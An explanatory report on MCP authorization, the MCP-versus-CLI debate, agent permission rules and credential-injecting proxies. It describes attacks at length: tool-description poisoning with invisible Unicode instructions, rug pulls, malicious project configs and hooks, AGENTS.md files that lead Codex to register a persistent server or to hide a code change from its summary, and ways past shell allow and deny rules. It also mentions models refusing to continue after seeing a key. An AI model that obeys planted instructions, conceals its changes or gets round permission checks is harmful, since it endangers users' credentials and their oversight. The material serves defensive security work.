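The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 is still in force in late 2026. The project had planned another release for December but moved it to 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's roadmap. The authorization rules are written for HTTP servers. A client without a token typically gets one as follows:

1. The client sends a request. The server refuses it and replies with the location of a document that names its authorization server, often along with the scopes the client needs.
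2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The address includes a `resource` parameter that identifies the MCP server.
3. The user signs in and approves the access, and the browser returns a temporary code to the client.
4. If the reply names the authorization server that sent it, the client checks the name against its own record. It then exchanges the code for an access token, again with the `resource` parameter.
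5. The client sends the token in a header with every request. It may not put the token in the web address, where it could easily end up in a log.

The client also creates a random secret at the start and must present it when exchanging the code, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. None of this involves the model, and neither the code nor the token needs to enter its context.

The `resource` parameter lets the authorization server bind a token to one MCP server, known as the token's audience. If the user also connects to a calendar server and its dishonest operator tries the calendar token on the issue server, the issue server must reject it because it was issued for a different server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the parameter gives this benefit only where the authorization server supports it, although clients must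 always send it.

The token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it on the issue server. The specification therefore recommends short-lived access tokens. For clients that cannot keep a permanent secret, such as most desktop programs, it also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

Without the ban on forwarding tokens, a client could give the MCP server a GitHub token to forward to GitHub. The token would then be on the agent's side, where a shell might read it, and the agent could call GitHub directly, bypassing any checks in the MCP server. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, GitHub's logs might also attribute the requests to the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

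But the rules do not limit what the server's own GitHub token permits. A server can follow all of them and still hold a token that is valid for a year and can be used to delete repositories in 40 projects.

The guidance on scopes is meant to limit the permissions in the client's token. A client should start with the scopes the server specifies and request more only when it needs them. If a hijacked agent calls a tool outside its token's scope, the server refuses, and the client may send the user back to the authorization server for approval, which gives the user a chance to notice something odd. However, if the server does not specify which scopes it needs, the client should request all the scopes on the server's published list. The guidance's rationale is that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide. If the list includes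 every scope, clients could easily end up with very broad tokens.

Many servers do not follow the rules. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, reports that developers still widely omit the `resource` parameter and the audience check, although it gives no figures. Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for an open-source server that connects agents to the file-sharing program Nextcloud, reports that the server passed tokens on and that both of its token-checking components broke the specification. The developers decided to remove the passthrough and replace the two components with one. A server can work well for its users without these protections, so a company that relies on them has to test for them.

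### The dispute over MCP and command-line tools

On 28 February 2026 the developer Eric Holmes published an essay arguing that command-line programs make MCP unnecessary. Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) reproduces its opening, in which Holmes says he is convinced that MCP offers "no real-world benefit". He argues that a model told to use `gh pr view 123` gets it right because models have learned from millions of manual pages, forum answers and shell scripts. He also says that command-line tools allow finer approval rules.

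Stacklok cites a Scalekit benchmark in which 10,000 GitHub operations cost about $3.20 through the command line and $55.20 through MCP. Stacklok attributes the gap to clients that load every tool's description at the start, whether or not the task needs it. Newer clients can load descriptions on demand, so the figures are weak evidence of how the two compare today.

Charles Chen, who works at the software company Motion, replied in *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* on his site chrlschn.dev. He agrees with much of the case for the command line. He writes that a model already knows common programs such as `git` and `curl` and should always use them instead of MCP. He also thinks a local stdio server usually adds complexity without much benefit over a simple command-line program.

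He defends remote servers in organisations. If each developer's agent calls a protected service from the command line, each developer needs a key to it. With a central MCP server, developers sign in through OAuth and the keys stay on the server. When a developer leaves, the company revokes their access and doesn't have to replace the keys, because the developer never had them. The company can also record which tools people use and where the tools fail.

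Most of these benefits come from the central server and would remain under a different protocol. Chen himself mentions that command-line users could send their calls through a server instead of holding keys. MCP adds a standard way to do this that many agents already support, so a company doesn't have to build its own sign-in process and client.

Sean Lynch made a narrower claim in a Hacker News comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June. He thinks MCP's real value is keeping authentication outside the agent's context window, and potentially outside the harness. He suggests its ideal form might be an authentication gateway for an existing interface "and nothing else". Such a gateway would protect the triage agent's token from theft, but if the agent were hijacked, the gateway would still authenticate its request to delete a repository.

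In the discussion on Hacker News, a core maintainer of MCP considered the debate rather pointless and advised people to use whatever works, but the idea of installing command-line programs with access to everything on a machine terrified him. Another participant, who had written another essay in favour of command-line tools, replied that he did not claim they were always more secure. A third thought the dispute missed the harder question of who gave the agent the right to act, for how long and within what limits.

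A remote server with narrow tools can help a developer working alone as much as it would help a large company. Stacklok considers the command line acceptable for such a developer, since an agent that inherits her credentials puts only her at risk, and recommends MCP for agents that act on behalf of others. This overlooks who writes the text that the agent reads. If she maintains a popular project, her agent may read issues from thousands of strangers, and her token may also reach her employer's private repositories.

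### Whose approval rules are finer?

Holmes's claim about approval rules is about which calls an agent may make without asking. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a call, deny it or make the program ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so a user can let the agent run `gh pr view` freely but require approval for `gh pr merge`.

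For MCP, rules match whole tool names. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide from the storage company Fast.io, points out that their precision therefore depends on how the server's developer divided up the tools. If a server has separate tools for viewing and merging a change, the user can set a different rule for each. If it has one `manage_pull_request` tool that takes the action as an argument, any rule covers both actions. Holmes is right about this kind of server, because a user who did not write it cannot split the tool.

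Users may write more careful rules for MCP tools than for a shell. *Stop asking me* (2026) publishes a configuration that allows three named tools for reading from the messaging service Slack and requires approval for tools that write. The configuration also allows every shell command with `Bash(*)`, including commands that deploy software to production, so the user relies on telling the agent not to deploy unless asked. This is one person's configuration and may not be typical, but it shows how a shell's broad usefulness can lead someone to approve every command.

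Careful shell rules also permit more than they seem to. The commands below are illustrations, and for each one the rule matches text that looks harmless:

| What the user allows | What the agent can then run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `python *` | Any Python program | Anything the account may do |
| `npm test` | The same command, after editing the project's test script | Whatever the new script contains |
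| `gh issue comment *` | `gh issue comment 214 --body-file settings.env` | A local file appears in a public comment |
| `gh issue edit *` | `gh issue edit 9 --repo company/payroll --title "x"` | A change in another repository |

Python is an interpreter, so a rule that allows an agent to run it doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. The rest of the command can be a program for any task. *Rule System*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, reports that auto mode removes allow rules for interpreters such as Python and Node, for shells, and for programs such as `ssh` and `sudo`. Ordinary development tools can have a similar effect. A coding agent needs to run tests and edit files, and if it can edit the file that defines the tests, it can use its permission to run them to run anything.

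A user could try to tighten the rules for `gh` by specifying which options may appear, but this is hard to do reliably. A program may accept its options in a different order or under shorter names, and the shell can fill in part of a command from a variable. A list of forbidden commands has more gaps. If a user denies `gh repo delete`, the agent can send the same deletion request with `gh api`, `curl` or a short script. Anthropic's documentation says deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but a rule still blocks only the commands it describes.

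The `add_label` tool, by comparison, accepts only an issue number and one of three labels. A rule that matches only the name of such a tool is precise enough, because the tool itself limits the arguments.

A sandbox makes up for some of the weakness of shell rules. The University of Vermont support page *claude code permissions sandboxing* explains that Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a command and every program it starts. A sandbox can therefore stop a Python program from opening a file, whatever the program contains. It usually cannot distinguish viewing a change from merging one, because both send encrypted requests to the same address with the same token. A read-only token would make the merge fail however the agent wrote the command.

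A tool server can also request the user's confirmation for some calls to a tool and not others. Since July 2026, a server has been able to answer a tool call by requesting more input from the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In Model Context Protocol's announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase said its tools could use this to confirm a query that would delete data. A server that analyses the query can request confirmation only when the query is destructive, whereas a rule based on the tool's name would require it for every query or for none. The protection depends on the client putting the question to a person. An agent whose shell can read the client's access token could send both the call and the confirmation itself.

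## Attack paths that tool servers add

A company that writes its own labelling server knows what the server does, but many agents use servers written by other people. Connecting to one always puts a stranger's text into the model's context, and it can also run a stranger's program on the user's machine. An agent with only a shell faces some of the same attacks through software packages and project files, so not every attack reported against a tool server is a reason to prefer the shell.

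### Servers that start with a project

The command that starts a local server can run any program, normally with the user's permissions. A malicious server can therefore read keys and private files as soon as it starts, before the model reads anything or calls a tool.

Users may install such a server from a public registry, a catalogue of available servers. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* reports that nine of eleven registries accepted a malicious test server without reviewing it.

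A server can also arrive as part of a project. Claude Code reads a `.mcp.json` file in the project's folder so that everyone working on the project gets the same servers. Anyone who can change this file can choose a program to run on other people's machines, and an attacker can publish a repository with a malicious `.mcp.json` already in it. Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a new folder, so their protection depends on when the prompt appears and how much information it gives.

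*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that the pair found for the security company Check Point. The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set points in a session. A project could define a start-up hook, which Claude Code ran without further confirmation once the user had accepted the trust dialog.

The second flaw was in how Claude Code handled tool servers. Two settings in a project's `.claude/settings.json` file approve the project's servers in advance. When these were set, Claude Code started a server before the user could read the trust dialog.

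The third let a project change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code sent some of these requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user had answered the dialog. Anyone who stole the key could read and change a whole team's files in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks run without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
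| Tool servers start before the user answers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| API key goes to an address the project chose | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 |

The dates come from Donenfeld and Vanunu, and the version numbers from The Hacker News, a security news site (not the forum Hacker News) that dates each fix to the following month. Anthropic fixed the first flaw with a clearer warning and the second by making servers wait for the user's approval. Accounts of the third fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the dialog, but the security company Adversa AI writes that a project can no longer set the address at all.

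In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed what a project could still do after the user accepted the dialog. The company tested four coding agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started the project's servers as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. "Yes" was the preselected answer in each, so pressing Enter was enough. The dialogs differed in what they told the user:

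| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could run code. It also let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic had apparently added this warning in response to the hooks report. Adversa AI found that version 2.1.129 asked only whether the user had created the project or trusted it, and mentioned that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here". A server that starts after this question, however, can read files anywhere in the user's account.

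Anthropic declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that users do not know what they are agreeing to. It also points out that a separate red warning, with "No, exit" preselected, appears when a project setting lets Claude use its built-in tools without asking. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the program.

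Anthropic's point is reasonable for projects that the user means to build or test, because their code will run anyway, but it is less convincing when someone opens an unfamiliar project to have the agent explain it. Gemini CLI's dialog shows that an agent can list the servers and still keep the feature.

Adversa AI describes two later attacks with the same result. In SymJack, a disguised file copy writes the settings after the user has accepted the dialog. DeepJack uses a link that opens Cursor's server installation dialog with a command too long to fit in the visible field.

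An automated build might never show anyone a dialog. Anthropic's official GitHub Action runs Claude Code without a terminal and enables the project's servers automatically. An outsider can add an `.mcp.json` file in a pull request, and the server it defines starts when the workflow runs on that pull request. In a test on its own repository, Adversa AI had such a server send the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address.

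GitHub normally withholds stored secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, so the damage depends on what the workflow's owner has made available. Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code this way on unreviewed changes and recommends keeping production credentials off any machine that does so.

Removing MCP would close only some of these routes. Hooks run at start-up without a tool server, and so do some features of ordinary code editors. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file, linked to an attacker it tracks, that Visual Studio Code processes when a developer opens the folder. An agent with a shell can also run hostile code because a project's documentation recommends it. The Hacker News (2026) reports an attack in which agents followed a README file and ran a program disguised as a security check.

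### Instructions in tool descriptions

An MCP server's tool names, descriptions and argument schemas all enter the model's context, and the server's operator can write anything in them. Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put hostile instructions to the model in this text.

Suppose the company connects its triage agent to another firm's translation server so it can read bug reports in any language. The translation tool's description could contain an instruction to include a link to an attacker's website in every comment the agent posts. Because the model receives every server's tool descriptions together, the agent might add the link through the company's own comment tool without calling the translator.

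A server can also use its tool descriptions to collect data. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tests a technique in which a tool appears to verify the user's session. The description of the tool's only argument tells the agent to paste in the full conversation, including any API keys. If the agent complies, the server's operator receives the keys as part of an ordinary tool call. The attacker gains little from a triage agent whose context holds only public issues, but much more from a coding agent whose user has pasted a key into the chat.

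A user typically approves a server once, in a dialog that shows the tools' names and sometimes their descriptions. The server can return different descriptions the next time the client requests the tool list, and MCP does not require the client to ask the user again. A server may notify clients that its tool list has changed, but this notice only prompts them to fetch the new list. Researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull".

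A similar weakness affected Cursor's configuration. In the MCPoison attack, as Forkast describes it, an attacker adds a harmless server to a shared project, waits for a colleague to approve it, and then replaces the entry with a malicious one. The replacement changes the program that runs, so the attack works without the model following any instruction.

Rashidi recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and ask for approval again if it changes. The check would be easy to build, but servers also change their descriptions for ordinary reasons. Users who see an approval request after every update may stop reading it.

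Rashidi's July 2026 study examined whether users and simple filters could notice hostile text. The test used a real MCP client and server exchanging actual protocol messages. Rashidi tested eight techniques from the server side and recorded for each whether the text arrived in the data that a client passes to the model, whether a keyword filter missed it, whether a simulated approval dialog hid it, and whether the protocol forced a new approval.

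All eight delivered their text, and none led to a new approval. The other two measurements varied:

| Technique | Missed by the filter | Hidden in the dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction in a description | No | No |
| Instruction about another server's tool | No | No |
| Instruction in invisible characters | Yes | Yes |
| Request for credentials in an argument's description | Yes | No |
| Default value that turns off a sandbox | Yes | No |
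| Tool with the same name as a trusted one | Yes | No |
| Instruction in a false error message | No | No |
| Description changed after approval | No | No |

The filter flagged text only if it contained both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". It flagged none of 25 ordinary descriptions. An attacker could evade the filter by phrasing a command as a setting, or by copying the name of a trusted tool and giving no instruction.

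The invisible characters come from a block of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. The block was originally meant for marking the language of a text, and it has a counterpart for each basic English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Common fonts do not draw these characters. A tool description can begin with "Formats code neatly." and continue with an instruction written in these characters, so the user sees only the first sentence while the client passes the whole text to the model.

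The study did not test any model, so it does not show how often a model would understand or obey such text. The simulated dialog removed invisible characters, so the result for the dialog follows partly from the study's design. A user would see a changed description only if the client displayed the description again, although the table lists the change as visible.

Rashidi got the same results with three Python libraries for building servers and treats this as evidence that the weakness lies in MCP itself. Two of the libraries belong to the same development kit, and all three sent the same prepared text, so the matching results mostly show that the libraries pass text on unchanged. The invisible characters are also among the easier problems to fix, since a client can display a marker in their place or reject any description that contains them. Rashidi knew of no mainstream client that did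 either.

Tool poisoning matters most with remote or well-confined servers. A malicious local server that runs with the user's rights can read a private key itself, without getting the model to fetch it. The operator of a remote server normally has no access to the user's files, but if the agent also has a shell, a poisoned description may lead the agent to read those files and send them to the operator.

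A shell agent reads text similar to tool descriptions in the help pages of command-line programs, but usually only when it opens them. An MCP client that loads all tool descriptions at the start exposes the model even to descriptions of tools it never uses.

### Hostile results and vulnerable servers

A malicious server can also keep its descriptions harmless and put instructions in its results. In Rashidi's test, one tool returned a false error message with a "recovery" step that would download and run a script. Legitimate servers can also pass on hostile text. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes an experiment in which planted error reports from Sentry led coding agents to run a test package. A shell agent has the same problem whenever it reads a web page or command output.

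Flaws in a server's own code are a separate risk because they can remove the limits that made the server useful. Rashidi lists several recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database. A server for controlling a simulated iPhone passed tool arguments to a shell without checking them properly, so an attacker who influenced those arguments could run commands. A data-science server ran scripts in a restricted Python environment that they could escape. Such flaws add little risk if the agent already has a shell on the same machine, but they give an agent without one access that the developer chose to withhold.

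Client software can have similar flaws. A malicious server could make mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote servers, run commands on the user's machine by sending a crafted address during sign-in. Users were exposed until they installed a fixed version, even though the server ran on another computer.

Vulnerable servers appear to be common, though the available figures are rough and don't measure successful attacks. Check Point found security problems in 40 per cent of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*. That figure does not separate minor from serious problems. CYFIRMA cites an April 2026 estimate by OX Security of more than 200,000 potentially vulnerable installations, all traceable to one design feature of the official development kit.

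A flaw in a tool server can be more serious than one in a command-line program that the agent runs under its own account, because the server may hold many people's credentials. CYFIRMA reports that in January 2026, more than 1,000 MCP gateways in the Clawdbot agent software exposed API keys and conversation histories to anyone who found the right address.

### Servers that an agent adds itself

An attacker who hijacks one session may lose control when that session ends. But if the agent can edit its own configuration, the attacker can have it add a malicious server that starts again in later sessions.

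The security company Forever Security found an attempt of this kind on a customer's computer and published its analysis on 22 October 2026 (Mynavi News, *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026). The attack used a file named `AGENTS.md`, in which developers normally leave instructions for coding agents (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). Websites can save files to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and operating systems do not treat text files as programs that need permission to run.

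Forever Security reproduced the attack with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When someone opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it first added a server called "project tools" to its settings and installed a malicious package from npm. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Codex wrote the entry to the machine-wide configuration, so every later session loaded the attacker's server in any folder.

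The attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in that folder, according to Help Net Security.

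Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which described a new server address as a company's internal gateway. In about half the attempts, Claude switched to the new address, and its requests then sent the user's login token to the researchers' server. That attack didn't need an MCP server. The researchers don't consider either result a bug that OpenAI or Anthropic could patch, because both agents were following instruction files as designed.

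The evidence of a similar problem in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, is weaker. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that Kiro read hidden instructions on a web page and rewrote its own list of MCP servers without the user's approval.

Besides registering a server, an agent with a shell could make an attack last by changing the shell's start-up file, scheduling a job or leaving instructions for later sessions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised software package wrote an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for Codex to insert a five-minute delay into a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not add much to the risk of a compromised package, which can already run code. That argument applies less well to the Downloads attack, where the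 attacker had no code running until Codex followed the instructions in a file.

### What a fixed server list prevents

An administrator can decide centrally which servers an agent may use. Companies have been able to do this for GitHub Copilot since August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) explains that they can allow or block servers by remote address, exact local command or name. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a managed file that supplies a fixed set of servers, and lists that filter the servers users add.

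According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's managed settings override project and user settings, so a cloned project cannot approve its own servers. If a hijacked agent adds a server to its configuration, the server will not load if the administrator's list excludes it. Build machines need the same settings. Few companies seem to use this protection. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's chief technology officer said he had not often seen a secure managed configuration.

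A list that identifies servers only by name would accept a malicious server called "linter" if the company allowed a real one with that name. Matching the exact command is safer, although a command that always downloads the latest version of a package may run different code after an update.

Updates to the agent can also change how it applies the list of allowed servers. Anthropic's documentation warns that newer versions of Claude Code no longer check most centrally supplied servers against that list. Any of these servers that an administrator relied on the check to block will start without notice after the upgrade, unless the administrator blocks them explicitly.

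An approved server on a fixed list can still change its descriptions, return hostile text or contain a flaw. A company can reduce these risks by reviewing a particular version of a server and running that version itself. The list also has no effect on hooks, software packages or instruction files. A hijacked agent with a shell may be unable to register the attacker's program as a server, but it can still run the program as an ordinary command.

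## How a credential-injecting proxy works

An agent can run any command without having access to the company's credentials. It works in a sandbox that contains a placeholder instead of the real token. Its requests go through an injecting proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the real token only to requests for the service it belongs to. The agent can keep using `gh`, `curl` and its own scripts, so nobody has to write a tool for each operation.

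### One request, step by step

Docker, whose software runs containers, offers sandboxes for coding agents that work this way. In the setup that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the proxy runs on the user's own machine, the host. Suppose the company moves its triage agent into such a sandbox. A developer first runs this command on the host:

```
sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'
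```

Docker saves the command that retrieves the token, `gh auth token`, rather than the token itself. When the proxy needs the token, the host runs this command and by default keeps the result for 55 minutes. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GH_TOKEN` contains only the text `proxy-managed`.

The agent now labels issue 214:

```
curl https://api.github.com/repos/company/app/issues/214/labels \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GH_TOKEN" \
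  -d '{"labels": ["bug"]}'
```

The request goes through these steps:

1. `curl` connects to the proxy and asks for a connection to `api.github.com`. It has no other route, because the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox for web traffic.
2. The proxy checks the egress rules. If they don't allow `api.github.com`, the request ends here.
3. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts, and decrypts the request.
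4. The proxy looks for a credential that belongs to this destination. Docker's built-in `github` service covers six domains, including `api.github.com`.
5. The proxy overwrites the authorization header with the real token, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and forwards the request.
6. GitHub adds the label and replies, and the proxy passes the reply to `curl`.

With the routine headers left out, the request leaves the sandbox like this:

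```
POST /repos/company/app/issues/214/labels
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed

{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

GitHub receives this:

```
POST /repos/company/app/issues/214/labels
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-REAL-TOKEN

{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

If a stranger's instructions lead the agent to send `$GH_TOKEN` to another website, the stranger receives the words "proxy-managed".

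Step 3 needs preparation because HTTPS is designed to stop intermediaries from reading or changing a request. A program such as `curl` accepts a connection only if the other side presents a certificate for the right domain, signed by a certificate authority the program trusts. The proxy therefore has its own certificate authority, and whoever sets up the sandbox adds it to the sandbox's trusted list. The proxy can then issue itself a certificate for `api.github.com` that `curl` accepts. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, creates a new authority for each sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell sets six environment variables to point programs to the authority, because `curl`, Git, Node and Python libraries look for trusted certificates in different places.

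Docker's proxy injects credentials only into HTTPS requests. Anyone on the network between the proxy and the service could read credentials sent over plain HTTP, so the proxy forwards plain HTTP requests without adding any.

*Credential proxy*, a tutorial from ZenML, a company that makes software for running AI workflows, demonstrates the injection with three containers. An agent in one container requests a page from a mock wiki in another, and a proxy in the third holds the wiki's token. The agent's log shows a `curl` command with no token. The proxy's log shows that the proxy added an authorization header, and the wiki's log shows a valid token and a successful reply. Listing the environment variables in the proxy's container prints the token, but doing the same in the agent's container does not.

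### How requests reach the proxy

The simplest variant changes the address the agent calls. exe.dev, a company that rents out virtual machines, uses the payment service Stripe as an example. Normally, a request goes to `api.stripe.com` and includes a secret key. In exe.dev's version, the request goes to `stripe.int.exe.xyz` without a key, and the proxy at that address adds the key and forwards the request to Stripe. The proxy doesn't need to present a certificate for `api.stripe.com`, because the program connects to the proxy's own address. But this works only for programs that let the user change the address, so a script with `api.stripe.com` written into it would fail.

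exe.dev's interest in hiding keys is partly practical. Some models refuse to continue once they have seen a key, because they consider it exposed. Others save the key in the notes they keep between sessions and later waste effort on a key that no longer works.

On exe.dev, any machine that can reach the proxy may use the key. Other services also require a token. Runloop's *Agent Gateways* describes a temporary gateway token that the agent uses in place of the model provider's key. Listen Labs' *We lied to our Claude Code agent* shows a configuration with a dummy key and a proxy address that ends in an HMAC, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The configuration blocks all other outbound traffic.

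In another variant, the developer sets `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, environment variables that many programs check for proxy settings. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, starts an agent this way with `varlock proxy run -- claude`. Varlock's *Credential proxy* explains that each secret gets its own placeholder, which can match a real key's format. Stripe's software library checks a key's format before it sends anything, so it would reject a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.

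Separate placeholders also let the proxy put a credential in unusual places. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's token in the URL path, so the agent builds the URL with a placeholder and OpenShell's proxy swaps in the token. The proxy can do the same in headers and query parameters, as NVIDIA's *Providers* explains.

LangSmith, a platform for building agents, intercepts traffic at the network layer instead. Loganathan (2026) points out in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that agents run code nobody has reviewed, and that some of it ignores proxy variables. The sandboxed program can call the service without a key. If each user needs a different token, the proxy requests one from the developer's sign-in service and keeps it for a set time. If that service fails to respond properly, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

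| Variant | What the sandbox holds | Which programs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed address | The proxy's address, sometimes with a temporary token | Those with a configurable address |
| Proxy variables | The proxy's address and usually placeholders | Those that read the variables |
| Network interception | Nothing, or placeholders | Any that use a supported protocol and trust the proxy's certificate |

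A product can combine these. Docker's proxy accepts programs that use the variables and also catches traffic from those that don't.

### What the protection depends on

The sandbox must not contain another copy of the real key. Developers usually give a coding agent their project folder, which may include a settings file with a password. Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. A user can also bring a token in by signing in to a service from inside the sandbox. Docker warned in an earlier version of its page that such a sign-in stored the real token in the sandbox if the agent came from a third party.

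The agent must not be able to read the proxy's memory or files. By default, Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent. Varlock says a determined agent could start a process outside the proxy's view and fetch the secrets from their source, so it recommends adding a sandbox. Docker's proxy already runs outside the sandbox, but its commands for fetching secrets can run helper programs on the host. If a helper is in a folder the sandbox can write to, the agent could replace it, and the host would run the agent's version. Docker tells users to keep helpers and their settings out of such folders.

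Egress rules should block connections that avoid the proxy. A direct request to GitHub wouldn't contain the token, so leaving the network open doesn't expose it. In ZenML's demonstration, for example, the agent can reach the wiki directly but gets an error. But an open network does let the agent contact other addresses, including the internal one that gives cloud machines their credentials. OpenShell always blocks that address. Varlock lets the agent connect anywhere unless the user chooses a strict setting.

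The proxy also has to verify where each credential is going. Suppose the agent connects to an attacker's server but writes `Host: api.github.com` in the request. A proxy that uses only the `Host` header to choose the token could send the GitHub token to the attacker. NVIDIA requires the name in the header to match the name of the server the agent is connecting to. Varlock's proxy also checks that the server has a publicly trusted certificate for its domain, so an attacker can't collect the token by redirecting the domain name to another machine.

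Some proxies did not tie credentials to destinations at first. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* lists this as a missing feature in an earlier state of OpenShell, when the listed endpoints did not yet restrict which requests could receive a credential. An agent with access to both GitHub and an unrelated website could apparently have sent the GitHub placeholder to the website, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real token. OpenShell now rejects such a request with an error. In a Hacker News discussion of the open-source proxy OneCLI, one developer realised that his own proxy replaced placeholders in requests to any destination.

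Even when a request is going to the right destination, a proxy can expose a credential by inserting it in the wrong part of the request. Docker has an experimental feature for credentials that its built-in services don't cover, and its proxy used to replace their placeholders anywhere in a request. If the triage agent's token had been one of these credentials, a stranger could have persuaded the agent to post its placeholder as a comment. The proxy would then have put the real token in a public comment, because the request was going to an approved GitHub address. Docker now replaces these placeholders only in chosen headers. OpenShell can still replace placeholders in request bodies, which some services require, but only if an operator turns this on for the endpoint.

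Finally, the service must not send the key back. A testing page or a detailed error message may repeat the request's headers, including the token the proxy added. OpenShell doesn't change responses. Docker's proxy masks the experimental kind of secret in its original form and in three common encodings, but Docker doesn't guarantee that this works, since a service could split the value across two fields. Varlock scans only small, uncompressed text, and the agent can avoid the scan by requesting a compressed reply.

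An agent has less freedom to evade these filters than to evade fnox's output filter, because the text comes from the service rather than from a command the agent chose. The OpenClaw project, whose agent program has its own injecting proxy, warns that a permitted service can send credentials back to the agent. It is safest to give the proxy only keys for services that have no reason to return them.

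### Secrets that still enter the sandbox

Some products inject certain credentials and hand others to the agent. Superserve, which hosts agents in small virtual machines, adds API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and other web services at the network level, so the agent never sees them. Database addresses, which usually contain a password, and secrets for signing data reach the agent as ordinary environment variables. In Superserve's example, a program in the sandbox prints nothing when it looks up `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` but prints the full value of `DATABASE_URL`. Superserve suggests a separate connection proxy for anyone who needs to hide the database password.

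OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to keep third-party credentials and their main application key outside the sandbox. OpenAI deliberately leaves one other key where the agent's code can read it, because the program that runs the agent's commands needs that key to connect to OpenAI. The key can only be used to connect environments, so a thief would gain much less from it than from the application key.

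NVIDIA's own pages are inconsistent about whether OpenShell keeps real credentials from agents. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents*, a promotional page from March 2026, states that the agent receives its credentials as environment variables, but also that agent code never receives the real values. *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, a similar page from June, first states that agents never see the real keys for external services, but its closing summary limits this claim to "managed inference traffic", which means requests to AI models.

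The technical documentation resolves most of this. According to NVIDIA, the environment variables exist but contain placeholders for every attached credential, including those for GitHub and GitLab. An older version of the same page, from before the software tied credentials to endpoints, also described placeholders. So the promotional pages are misleading about the variables, and OpenShell doesn't appear to have Superserve's split between hidden and visible secrets. However, the proxy can replace a placeholder only in traffic that it handles as HTTP. Someone whose agent needs a database password would have to supply it another way, most obviously by putting it in the sandbox.

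### Programs and protocols that don't fit

Some programs ignore the proxy variables. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()`, Node's standard function for making web requests. From version 24 of Node, a developer can set another variable to make `fetch()` use the proxy. A more general remedy is a transparent proxy, to which the operating system redirects all outbound connections. Two developers in the Hacker News discussion had built one because of Node. Docker also catches this traffic, but Docker's *Policies* notes that the proxy only enforces egress rules on such traffic and cannot inject credentials. A program that ignores the variables in a Docker sandbox therefore gets no token, which is inconvenient but safe.

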